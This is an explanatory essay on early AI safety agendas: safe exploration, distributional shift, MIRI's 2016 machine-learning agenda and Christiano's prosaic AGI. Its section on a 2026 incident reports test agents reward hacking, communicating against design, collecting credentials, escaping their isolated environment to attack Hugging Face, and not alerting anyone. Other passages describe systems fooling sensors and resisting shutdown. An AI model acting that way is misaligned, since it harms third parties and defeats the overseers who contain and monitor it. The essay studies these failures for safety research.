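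An agent can explore less if it first learns from recordings of an expert and then departs only slightly from what the expert did. But recordings of a good pilot, for example, contain few recoveries from a beginner's mistakes. An agent can make those mistakes harmlessly in simulation, where engineers already trained many robots. Because simulators are incomplete, Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

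In bounded exploration, the agent may explore freely within a region where even the worst action is recoverable. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because there is time to rescue it. One definition of the region requires that the agent can reverse any action it takes there. A related method uses a trusted policy and lets the agent dive towards the ground, for example, as long as that policy could still pull out in time. Both methods work best with a good model of the environment, which an agent that needs to explore often lacks.

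The last approach is for the agent to ask a person before doing anything risky. The agent may need to try too many things, or try them too quickly, for a person to check them all, so it has to judge which actions are dangerous enough to ask about. It also needs something safe to do while it waits, which is easy for a mopping robot but harder for a car on a motorway.

### When the data in use differ from the training data

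Any of these safeguards can fail if the agent's surroundings change after it has learned about them. Amodei and colleagues write p₀ for the distribution of the training data (how often each kind of case occurs in it) and p* for the distribution the system encounters in use. They want a system trained on p₀ to often perform well on p* and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help.

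The second demand matters because a system can fail without any warning. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcripts of noisy ones. An agent might overload a power grid because it perceives, wrongly but with high confidence, that a region is short of power. Safety checks that rely on trained networks have the same weakness. A network that decides whether a robot's route is clear may fail on an unfamiliar scene, where the robot most needs the check.

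Suppose a classifier learns from photographs taken mostly in sunshine and then goes to work somewhere cloudy:

| Weather | Share in training | Share in use | Error rate | Weight, p*(x)/p₀(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 90% | 10% | 2% | 1/9 |
| Cloudy | 10% | 90% | 30% | 9 |

On photographs like those in training, the classifier's error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. In use, the proportions of the two kinds of photograph are reversed, so the rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30%, or 27.2%. The classifier has not changed, and an engineer who relies on the original test results will still expect 4.8%.

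She can correct this if she assumes covariate shift, which means that the mixture of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same, or p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), where x is the photograph and y is its correct label. She then weights each test photograph by p*(x)/p₀(x). Among 1,000 photographs from the original mixture, the classifier gets 18 of the 900 sunny ones wrong and 30 of the 100 cloudy ones. The weighted number of errors is 18 × 1/9 + 30 × 9 = 272 in 1,000, which matches the 27.2%. To calculate the weights, she needs photographs from the new place but no labels for them. She can also use the weights to retrain the classifier.

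The method becomes unreliable when p₀ and p* are far apart. If only one of the 1,000 photographs were cloudy, its weight would be 900. The estimated error rate would be about 0.2% if the classifier labeled that photograph correctly and about 90% if it didn't. If there were no cloudy photographs, the calculation would divide by zero, and the engineer would have no evidence about how the classifier performs on 90% of its deployment inputs.

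Covariate shift is also an untestable assumption, because testing it would require correct labels from the new environment. Amodei and colleagues consider that lack of testability especially bad for safety, and they discuss methods from econometrics that assume less. For example, one method assumes only that y = w·x + v, where the noise v averages zero for every x. The same w then minimizes the average squared error however the distribution of inputs changes, with no further assumptions about the noise.

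Another approach is to estimate a system's error rate without labels. In a simple version, two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions with the same error rate and make their mistakes independently. If they agree on 82% of new photographs and do better than chance, each must be wrong 10% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This could help even if the new photographs look nothing like the old ones, since an engineer who sees a high estimate knows not to trust the answers. But if clouds cause both classifiers to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often and the estimate will be too low.

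An agent that detects a shift still has to decide how to respond. There may be no time to ask a person, and it may be unclear what to ask. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the agent could seek better information, for instance by moving closer to someone it cannot hear, or by first trying a dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled environment. Responding well to an unfamiliar situation may therefore require safe exploration.

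### The tank parable and "knows what it knows" learning

MIRI's machine-learning agenda covers almost the same problem under the name "inductive ambiguity identification". It aims for a system that detects when its training data do not settle how to classify a new case, and asks a person only then. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and it has learned to measure brightness. The paper also gives a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier identified the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

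Reweighting cannot help in the tank example because the training set contains no Soviet tanks under cloud to upweight. Two hypotheses, "tank type matters" and "brightness matters", fit every photograph equally well. A good learner would detect this ambiguity and request the label of a photograph such as one of an American tank in sunshine.

A "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when all of them agree. On a Soviet tank in sunshine the two hypotheses agree, so it answers. On an American tank in sunshine they disagree, so it outputs a symbol meaning "I don't know", and a person supplies the label, which eliminates the brightness hypothesis. If every hypothesis gives definite answers and the labels are reliable, each label eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 20 hypotheses, one of them right, needs at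 most 19 labels and never gives a wrong answer.

This guarantee is stronger than what Amodei and colleagues asked for, a system that often performs well and detects when it does not. Taylor and colleagues were also dissatisfied with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers and guarantees that the right one is in the set about 95% of the time. They had in mind systems for which one error could be catastrophic.

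This approach assumes realisability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is correct. Suppose the Soviet tanks were all photographed in sunny woods, and the learner's only hypotheses concern brightness and trees. When it is shown an American tank in a sunny wood, both hypotheses classify the tank as Soviet, so the learner does too, without asking anyone. The hypotheses agree because they are wrong in the same way, like the two classifiers misled by clouds.

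Researchers had efficient KWIK methods only for simple cases, such as a small set of hypotheses. In a version that relaxes realisability, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Taylor and colleagues also point out that the Soviets might disguise their tanks once they learned about the classifier. The same photograph could then have a different right answer, which would also break the covariate shift assumption.

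### Robustness research under a new name?

Amodei and colleagues had little earlier work to draw on for side effects and reward hacking, and they presented their own ideas as preliminary. For exploration and distributional shift, they mostly reviewed existing work from robotics, statistics, control theory and econometrics. This extended the field to include many established researchers, such as those who had spent years keeping experimental helicopters in the air, whether or not they had any opinion about superintelligence.

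A natural objection is that the new agenda relabelled ordinary robustness research. Companies that sold speech recognisers already wanted them to work in noisy rooms, and would have paid for the research under any name. If all such work counts as alignment, the field can seem to grow quickly while hardly anyone works on the dangers it was founded to address.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged a "sizable" body of earlier work on both problems and asked whether its methods would still be adequate for more autonomous systems in more complicated environments. A collision-avoidance rule is enough for a helicopter but probably not for an agent with thousands of ways to fail. Soares and Fallenstein had included ambiguity identification in MIRI's 2014 agenda as part of value learning, which suggests that interest in distributional shift was not limited to robustness researchers.

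The objection is right about much individual research. A method that makes a classifier more accurate on blurred photographs serves the first demand, performing well, but may not help with the second, detecting when performance is bad. The reply is much stronger for work on the second demand, since a system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can hand control to someone else before it does damage. Neither demand quite covers a system that remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, a problem that researchers named only later.

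### Exploration by language-model agents

Both problems now arise in everyday use as well as in training. A language-model agent, which can run programs, edit files and send messages, often has to explore a computer system it has never seen. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with a model that only produces text, because a developer can filter out a harmful sentence but not a file deletion that has already happened.

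*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Agents overwrote or otherwise altered files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Among the reports that indicated whether recovery was possible, 40% involved unrecoverable harm. These reports show that current agents make the irreversible mistakes researchers feared in 2016, but they don't measure how often agents cause damage, because people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a harmless slip.

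Developers still use some of the approaches proposed in 2016, especially limits on what an agent may do and human checks. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions that let an agent edit files and run tests freely but require it to ask the user before deleting branches or sending messages. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes training that makes agents better at exploring unfamiliar environments, and leaves safety to permissions, monitoring, constrained environments and human oversight.

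These rules work only if somebody can tell which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility, with 21.5% in the least reversible class under the draft labels. That class includes any tool meant to deliver content to outsiders, because nobody can make the recipients forget it. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more pessimistic. Reversibility is hard to judge partly because it depends on what happens later. Restoring a saved copy of a file undoes an agent's edit, but it can also erase a colleague's later work.

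Waghmare and Sufi also applied their approval rule to recordings of earlier agent runs. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the rule would have required human approval 1,904 times, for more than a fifth of the agents' actions. A user watching one agent could probably handle that, but a company running thousands of them could not. Amodei and colleagues had expected this difficulty with human checks.

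The idea behind KWIK learning also returns in *SafeCommit* (2026), where an agent that relies on stored memories may act only if the action is safe under every interpretation that is still plausible. If its memory indicates that a folder contains scratch files, but someone may since have put the folder to another use, the agent must rule out that possibility before deleting anything. Like the tank classifier, the agent is protected only if the possibilities it considers include the true one.

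### A hard case: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was an accident in the 2016 sense, but it is less clear which of the five problems the attack belongs to.

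Reward hacking best explains the agents' motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to cheat on the tasks as a primary driver of the incident. METR used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and they classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer (the program that would mark their work) or information about it. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. The behaviour therefore probably began as reward hacking in training.

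But the attack on Hugging Face did not raise anyone's score. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating and could have submitted it. They had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, but OpenAI's version did not. If the agents had known this, they would have lost their main reason to attack Hugging Face, although they would still have cheated.

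That mistake looks a little like distributional shift, because the agents confidently relied on a description of a different version of the test. It does not fit the definition well, since there is no evidence that a difference between training and test data caused it. But the models' surroundings certainly affected their behaviour. OpenAI later found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure on these tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An engineer who had measured that tendency only under those conditions would have badly underestimated it in the July test, much as the engineer with the sunny photographs expected an error rate of 4.8%.

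The harm to Hugging Face was also a side effect, since the task did not mention other companies' computers and OpenAI did not want agents to break into them. It was closer to MIRI's example of stripping the neighbours' houses for bricks than to breaking a vase on the way across a room, because the agents broke in to get what was inside. METR classified 66 of the 100 as interested in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. Turner and colleagues designed their penalty on gains in ability to discourage that kind of acquisition, but nobody has shown that it would work in such a setting.

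Some evidence also supports unsafe exploration. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. METR found opportunistic exploration in 44 of the 100 cases it classified. Some agents also ran experiments that permanently broke their own runs, which is unsafe exploration in the plainest sense. The attack itself is different, because the concern in 2016 was that an agent would not understand the consequences of its actions. METR found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. METR searched roughly 1,300 transcripts and found at most six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried to.

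Reward hacking is the best single label, but it leaves out much of what made the incident serious. The five problems mostly concern one system with one objective, whereas these agents took on goals from each other. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another told it to go ahead. The incident also blurs the distinction Amodei and colleagues drew between accidents and security, because the attacker was the system OpenAI was testing. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, says the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

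The division is more useful for choosing repairs, because each fault can have its own remedy. OpenAI is isolating its test environments more thoroughly, which is a form of bounded exploration, but the July agents escaped through weaknesses in the boundary that its designers did not know about. OpenAI has also extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning. The monitoring did not cover the July tests, and OpenAI believes that if it had, it would have triggered an alert more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

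During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents had become confident that their task was impossible, so they met the demand that a system know when it is performing badly. But they did not then stop or ask for help. OpenAI is now also expanding training that rewards models for doing so.

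## MIRI's agenda for advanced machine-learning systems

In MIRI's 2016 agenda for machine learning, Taylor and colleagues consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system not knowing something it could discover, or on its being unable to think of some strategy. The test environment used for the agents that broke into Hugging Face depended on this kind of ignorance. The agents left it through weaknesses that OpenAI did not know about, and it was secure only as long as no agent found them.

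Suppose an engineer hides a second camera in the office to catch a cleaning robot that disables its own vision. This works because the robot doesn't know about the camera. Amodei and colleagues could have accepted that as a modest practical gain, since they listed trip wires among their defences. The camera fails MIRI's standard because a more capable robot would find it.

Taylor and colleagues also wanted much stronger guarantees than machine-learning engineers usually ask for, such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." With an error rate of one in a million, a system that makes a million decisions a day would still make about one mistake a day, and a single mistake might be catastrophic. They rejected methods that would work in theory but be too inefficient to use in practice. Following Christiano, they argued that if alignment methods do not keep up with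 the systems' intelligence, a large gap will open between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently.

### Large tasks instead of human values

In a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor said the aim was to learn how to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out large, useful tasks, such as curing cancer or building a million houses. Her definition of a task excluded goals as abstract as learning human values and doing whatever people would endorse on reflection. She hoped task-directed systems would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, after which people could work on more ambitious systems with less time pressure.

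The agenda assumes that future systems will resemble more powerful versions of present ones, that AGI will probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that building task-directed AGI is a good idea. Taylor was not confident that all three assumptions were true. A contributor to the online discussion *MIRI update and fundraising case* called the scenario relatively pessimistic because it leaves little time for research and involves systems hardly more principled than the deep learning of the time.

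Taylor and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies. They might reject one that fills the world with robotic laboratories and badly damages the biosphere. The agenda looks for ways to get plans of the acceptable kind, and it divides the work between two aims that come from MIRI's 2014 agenda:

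- Value specification means making it easier to express what people intend as an objective function. In this example, it would mean capturing "find a cure without doing anything drastic" precisely enough for a machine to pursue.
- Error tolerance means designing systems that avoid large side effects and dangerous incentives even when the objective function is somewhat wrong. The system would refrain from damaging the biosphere even if nobody had remembered to mention it.

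Taylor and colleagues do not assign all eight of their topics to one aim or the other, and they say the line between the two can be blurry. Inductive ambiguity identification, robust human imitation and generalisable environmental goals mainly concern value specification. Impact measures, mild optimisation and averting instrumental incentives mainly concern error tolerance. Informed oversight and conservative concepts serve both aims.

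### Imitating a trusted person

Nobody can write down everything that a general-purpose system should value. Robust human imitation instead gives the system the goal of doing what a trusted person would have done after some time to think. If the system does this correctly, the outcome should be no worse than if that person had the system's abilities. But the system might still take strange shortcuts, such as operating on the person's brain to find out more accurately what they would have done.

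The research problem is to find a measurable score that always improves as the imitation improves. Taylor and colleagues consider generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces answers and a second tries to distinguish them from a person's. Training rewards the first network for fooling the second. If the second network can judge grammar but not content, the first may learn to write grammatical nonsense. In her talk, Taylor asked how much smarter the second network would have to be than the first. A similar question motivates informed oversight.

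Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a person's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing, then pursues that reward. Researchers had already used it to teach helicopters to fly as well as human pilots. But it assumes that people act roughly optimally. If a tired driver misses a turning, a learner that treats every action as deliberate will infer that the driver preferred the longer route.

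Imitation may also be an inefficient way to do hard tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engine design. Language models have since made imitation look much more practical because they begin by learning to predict text that people wrote, though this training doesn't provide the kind of guarantee MIRI wanted.

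### The sandwich that fools every sensor

A reinforcement learner's reward usually depends on what its sensors report, but its designer cares about the world. Suppose the task is to put a sandwich in a room, and the designer trains the system with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when they see food. The system could make a sandwich, or it could put a printed picture of one in front of the camera, place a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick the person into pressing the button. The training data do not distinguish these plans, because both produce the same readings.

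Adding sensors makes deception harder, but a capable enough system could fool those as well. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would give the deceptive plan a low score even if it knew how to carry it out. Their proposal begins with a state of the world, G, in which there is certainly a sandwich, perhaps because a person has just put one there while the system watched. The system then learns a function φ that summarises any state as a short list of numbers, and scores a state S by how close its summary is to that of G:

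U(S) = −(distance between φ(S) and φ(G))

The score depends on the summary that φ produces. The real sandwich and the printed picture look the same now, but they would look different if somebody moved the camera. So the system should learn a φ that helps it predict what it would observe after any future action. φ would then summarize the picture differently from the sandwich, and the picture would get a lower score.

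A "delusion box" defeats this version. The system unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a virtual world that contains a sandwich no matter how it moves the camera. Every future observation matches those from a room with a real sandwich, so φ may give both states the same summary. This would be more trouble than making a sandwich, but it could be the easier option when the real task is very difficult.

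Taylor and colleagues suggest looking at the past as well, by preventing φ from changing quickly. Suppose φ is a single number, 10 with a sandwich and 0 without, and can change by at most 1 per step. Just before entering the box, the system could still see the empty table, so φ is 0. Just after, φ can be no higher than 1, which is far from the goal. But as it stands, the limit applies only to single steps, so φ might climb to 10 if the system stayed in the box for ten steps. Taylor and colleagues thought the approach worth exploring but had not worked it out formally or tested it.

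### Ordinary screwdrivers

Suppose a designer shows a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and asks for more screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept an extremely small screwdriver, which is cheap to make but useless. The strictest rule accepts only the 10,000 originals, and the system cannot copy any of them exactly, so it makes nothing. A conservative concept would lie between these rules, and the system would make ordinary screwdrivers.

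Training an accurate classifier does not solve this, because a system that searches for the object its classifier rates highest is also searching for the classifier's mistakes. In a known example from Taylor's talk, a classifier identified a photograph as a panda with 57% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers made a tiny change to the image. Adding such images to the training data helps somewhat, but people may find the strangest ones hard to label, and new ones can still fool the classifier.

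Conservative concepts and ambiguity identification handle borderline cases differently. In an example from MIRI, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity would ask somebody whether cats are food. A robot with a conservative concept of food would assume they are not, since it is safer to overlook some food than to cook something that isn't food. The two methods could also work together if the concept included only unambiguously positive cases. Taylor and colleagues doubted whether "conservative concept" picked out a single natural idea, so part of the research was to find out what would count as a good conservative concept.

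### Quantilisation and the 1/q bound

Mild optimisation aims to make a system stop once it has done a task well enough. Otherwise, a system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips could use every available resource to check that it had made 1,000 and that its sensors were working. In Taylor's example, a sandwich-making robot might succeed 99.9% of the time by just making the sandwich, but 99.9999% of the time if it also prevented anyone from switching it off. A system that maximises its chance of success therefore has a reason to interfere with its operators.

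Asking a system for a good enough result does not reliably prevent extreme plans. Bostrom suggested having a system accept any plan that meets a threshold, such as a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. But the first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would also meet the threshold.

Taylor had proposed another method, quantilisation, in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. It needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans careful people would propose and how often they would propose each one. The system ranks the plans by how well it expects them to work, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how often people would propose it.

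This limits the harm from anything that the ranking leaves out. If people would propose plan a with probability p(a), the system chooses it with probability at most p(a)/q, because keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each surviving plan by at most 1/q. Let c(a) be a hidden cost that is never below zero. Then

expected cost = Σ (chance of choosing a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost of the trusted distribution)

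Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which would cause a disaster with a cost of 1, while the rest have a cost of 0. Picking a plan at random has an expected cost of 0.001. With q = 0.1, the system picks at random from the best 100 plans. In the worst case, the disastrous plan is among them and the system chooses it with probability 1/100, so the expected cost is 0.01, which is exactly the bound. A maximiser always takes the top-ranked plan, so if that is the disastrous one, the expected cost is 1.

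The bound holds however good the system is at ranking plans, so quantilisation passes MIRI's test about ignorance. It limits the average cost but leaves some chance of disaster, so it does not guarantee zero significant mistakes. Taylor and colleagues say that quantilising is the best strategy if the hidden cost is assumed to be as unfavourable as it can be without making the average action costly.

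In many important cases, the bound is useless. With q = 0.001 in the example above, it rises to 1, which allows certain disaster. A hard task may need a q that small or smaller. If only one in a million plans that people propose would cure a disease, a system that is likely to find a cure must choose from roughly the best millionth of them, and the bound is a million times the original expected cost. Repeated choices also weaken the protection, since 100 choices with an expected cost of 0.01 each can add up to 1. If the trusted distribution contains a small chance of an enormous harm, its expected cost may be unacceptable to begin with. Taylor and colleagues saw the main problem as finding a distribution that is safe to sample from but whose best 1% will probably do the job.

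They also suggested an experiment with Atari-style games containing bugs that an agent could exploit through a very clever sequence of moves. Researchers could then compare methods for getting a high score without using the bugs.

### Systems that do not resist their operators

The last topic, averting instrumental incentives, is about designing systems that don't tend to gather resources and resist correction. Steve Omohundro described these tendencies in 2008, and the argument behind *Superintelligence* is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to do both.

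It is hard to choose rewards that make a system leave its off switch under human control. Suppose a system gets 10 points for finishing its task and 8 for shutting down when people ask. It gains by preventing them from asking. If shutting down earns 12 points, it gains by provoking them into asking. If finishing and shutting down both earn 10, it has no reason to influence whether people ask, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

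Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that neither causes nor prevents a change in its objective, that tries to preserve people's ability to change it, and that has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the mechanism for making such changes. They knew of no design with all of these properties. A general solution might also remove other dangerous incentives, including any incentive to obtain more computing power. That would make mild optimisation much easier, because engineers could limit a system's abilities without worrying that it would extend them.

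Other researchers hoped that a system uncertain about its objective would cooperate, since it would have reason to treat its operators carefully if it believed that only they knew the right objective. Taylor and colleagues reply that this counteracts the dangerous incentives but does not eliminate them. If the system wrongly became confident that people value only the sensation of pleasure, for instance, it would again have reason to gather resources and ignore objections. Agents collected credentials during the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that this problem is no longer only theoretical, though nobody has shown that they did so for the general reasons Omohundro gave.

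### How the three agendas correspond

When MIRI published the agenda, it included a chart relating the topics to those in *Concrete Problems* and in its own 2014 agenda. The rows below follow that chart:

| 2014 agenda | *Concrete Problems* | Machine-learning agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Reward hacking | Generalisable environmental goals |
| Ambiguity identification | Distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification |
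| Domesticity | Side effects | Impact measures |
| None | Scalable oversight | Informed oversight |
| Decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection | None | None |
| None | Safe exploration | None |
| None | None | Robust human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimisation, averting instrumental incentives |

MIRI treats its two versions of ambiguity identification as the same problem, and "domesticity" as another name for impact measures. It describes the other matches as similarities, some very rough. It links environmental goals to reward hacking, for example, because a system whose goal was about the actual state of a room would gain nothing by faking a sensor reading.

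Four of the eight topics therefore had no counterpart in either of the other agendas. They were slightly less new than the chart suggests, because Taylor and colleagues say that the 2014 agenda covered part of one of them, averting instrumental incentives, under the name "corrigibility". Decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, which were all in the 2014 agenda, have no counterpart in either of the 2016 papers. MIRI had not abandoned those topics, but a machine-learning researcher could read its new agenda without knowing them.

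### How the programme ended

In May 2016, MIRI assigned half its research team to the programme, which Taylor led. In a strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) predicted modest progress from Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey. Open Philanthropy, which was weighing whether to fund MIRI, counted the agenda's greater focus on machine learning as a reason to think that MIRI's research could improve.

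Progress on the new agenda was slower than MIRI had predicted. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) rates each year's work from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and classifies most of the agenda under error tolerance and value specification. MIRI had predicted a 3 in both areas for 2016, but gave itself a 1 and a 2. It gave its work on logical uncertainty and related questions a 5. For 2017 it predicted only a 1 in both areas. MIRI was rating its own results, but it had little reason to underrate a programme it had just announced.

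LaVictoire and Taylor had both left MIRI by the time of its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). In December, *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) placed most of the agenda under "robust delegation", one of four new divisions of agent foundations. Robust delegation covers how an agent can trust another agent, such as an AI system or a successor, to do work for it. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) says MIRI had reduced its focus on the machine-learning agenda because the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research, though it still considered the problems highly important.

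Taylor explained her own decision in a personal note, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (the initials stand for the agenda's title). She reports concrete work on only one of the eight problems, ambiguity identification, which she pursued with Carey's help. Her 2016 talk describes the idea. The system has a set of beliefs Q about which rule is correct, the true distribution of rules is P, and

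Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

for every rule f. With k = 20, the system gives each rule at least a twentieth of the probability it deserves. So if a strategy has an expected cost of 0.001 by the system's own beliefs, its true expected cost is at most 0.02, by the same reasoning as for quantilisation. The first results were promising, but in the later note she thinks this line of work was probably a dead end.

She doubts that anyone could state the problem of environmental goals mathematically. She had come to think that it was philosophically hard, and that formalising people's present ideas about it would fail because those ideas are confused. She does not discuss the other problems individually, but says of the agenda as a whole that she and others had come to understand many of the problems slightly better, though still vaguely and not in a way that had led towards solutions.

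Her main explanation is how she chose the problems. She picked them because they seemed important, existing methods had known flaws, and there was some vague reason to think better methods were possible, such as the fact that people somehow manage. By contrast, researchers had a strong intuition that logical uncertainty was solvable before anyone had solved much of it. The agenda also exposed the hardest parts of alignment at once, because it asked how to make a powerful learner fully safe. She preferred theory, but these problems did not suit pure theory because it was unclear what a solution would look like. The agenda had also appealed to her partly because outsiders could understand it, and she no longer gave that much weight.

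### A poor test of the problems

The difficulty of stating the problems in terms of machine learning cannot explain why work slowed on all eight topics. Quantilisation has a precise statement and a short proof, and the games with hidden bugs needed no new philosophy. The explanation is more plausible for other topics. In the sandwich example, Taylor and colleagues could describe the failure clearly but could not say in general what it means for a goal to be about the world. They also doubted whether conservative concepts are one thing.

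The team's staffing better explains the lack of results. Taylor writes that she was officially the lead but mostly worked on logical induction, the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, a problem about misaligned reasoning inside idealised predictors, and then strategy. MIRI was only starting to hire engineers to test machine-learning ideas in the spring of 2017. About a year of part-time work by people who preferred proofs is a weak test of an agenda that also called for experiments. Meanwhile, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human preferences, and others soon tested penalties for side effects in gridworlds.

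Those researchers made progress partly because they showed that a method worked on the systems they had, and gave up MIRI's standard of proving that it would work on far more capable ones. An experiment cannot prove that, and a proof needs a formal definition of success, which most of the eight topics lacked. The agenda's position between the other two was therefore hard to maintain. People who insisted on guarantees had reason to return to the foundations, as Taylor did when she turned to idealised predictors and MIRI did when it refiled the problems, while those who wanted results from neural networks had reason to accept weaker evidence.

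In April 2017, as its work on these problems was winding down, MIRI said that it now expected AGI somewhat sooner than before, and gave more weight to the possibility that AGI would share features with current machine learning. It therefore had more reason to want answers, so doubts about the scenario do not explain why the work ended. Christiano, who had supplied many of the original ideas, kept looking for alignment methods that would apply to neural networks and still work as they became more capable.

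## Prosaic AGI and the argument for aligning it first

In his November 2016 essay, Christiano asked alignment researchers to plan for "prosaic AGI", a system that can do what people do and is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would use familiar kinds of methods, far more computing power and a great deal of engineering. Prosaic alignment is research on getting such a system to do what people want, and Christiano thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research at the time.

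Engineers have new ideas about neural networks every month, so the definition of prosaic AGI needs a way to tell which ones matter. Christiano offered one in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Suppose AI researchers hand over a black box that turns inputs into outputs and adjusts itself to improve the scores somebody gives those outputs. An alignment researcher who knows how to use that box safely does not need to know what is inside. Even if machine-learning researchers find a later system very different from those of 2018, the alignment methods still apply as long as it works like the box.

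A network with a 2016 design and a million times more computing power clearly counts as prosaic, while a system whose designers had discovered the principles of reasoning and coded them in does not. The "brain-like AGI" that Steven Byrnes expects in *Foom & Doom 2* is a harder case. It would use whatever algorithmic tricks let people invent language and science from scratch. Byrnes thinks it will be a much bigger change than the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, but he still classes it as machine learning. Such a system doesn't meet the essay's definition, because it would depend on new ideas about intelligence, but it could pass the black-box test if its builders trained it by scoring its outputs. The test is the better guide here because the argument depends on whether today's alignment work would still be useful.

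Someone can believe that prosaic AGI is possible without thinking that current systems are nearly good enough. In 2018 Christiano gave somewhat less than even odds that the existing wave of enthusiasm would continue until human-level AI. A "prosaic" system could still be powerful and hard to align. The essay is largely about superhuman systems, and Christiano was pessimistic about a world that relied on them without better alignment methods.

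Prosaic alignment also includes theory. Christiano ran experiments at OpenAI, but he also wanted people to write down alignment schemes that might work however capable AI became. He told 80,000 Hours that most machine-learning researchers saw little value in working out such a scheme before they had the system. He thought researchers could use philosophy, experiments with people or trained models to study questions such as whether debate favours the truth.

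### A company run by a reinforcement learner

Christiano expected the builders of a superhuman prosaic system to use RL, because extending other methods beyond human performance seemed to require new ideas. His example is a decentralised autonomous organisation, in effect a company run by software, with profit as its reward. Suppose it can earn $5 million by making cheaper widgets or $8 million by persuading a government to weaken a safety law. RL reinforces the more profitable choice, so the company learns to lobby. Christiano also mentions extortion and manipulation.

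The arrangement can work well while the company is weak. Its shareholders collect the value it creates as long as they control its computers and its reward signal. If existing laws are enough to govern the company, everyone else probably benefits too, even if it reinvests all its profits. But these safeguards fail once such companies are much more powerful than their owners and the police. The shareholders didn't want profit regardless of the consequences, but nobody knew how to express what they wanted as a reward.

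Limiting what such systems may do would give an economic advantage to anyone who ignored the limits, and if the systems were powerful enough, a few defectors could overtake everyone else. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure was "in some sense" the only reason there was a problem, although he then guessed that about a third of the problem would remain without competition, since most people want nicer things next year. He wanted aligned systems to be about as useful as unaligned ones, because a safe method that made a company much less productive would leave the incentive to defect in place.

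He thought people would probably cope even if prosaic AGI arrived before anyone knew how to align it. But he saw this scenario as one of the few plausible ways for humanity to damage its future permanently, and he was unwilling to accept a significant risk of it.

### Would building it teach people how to align it?

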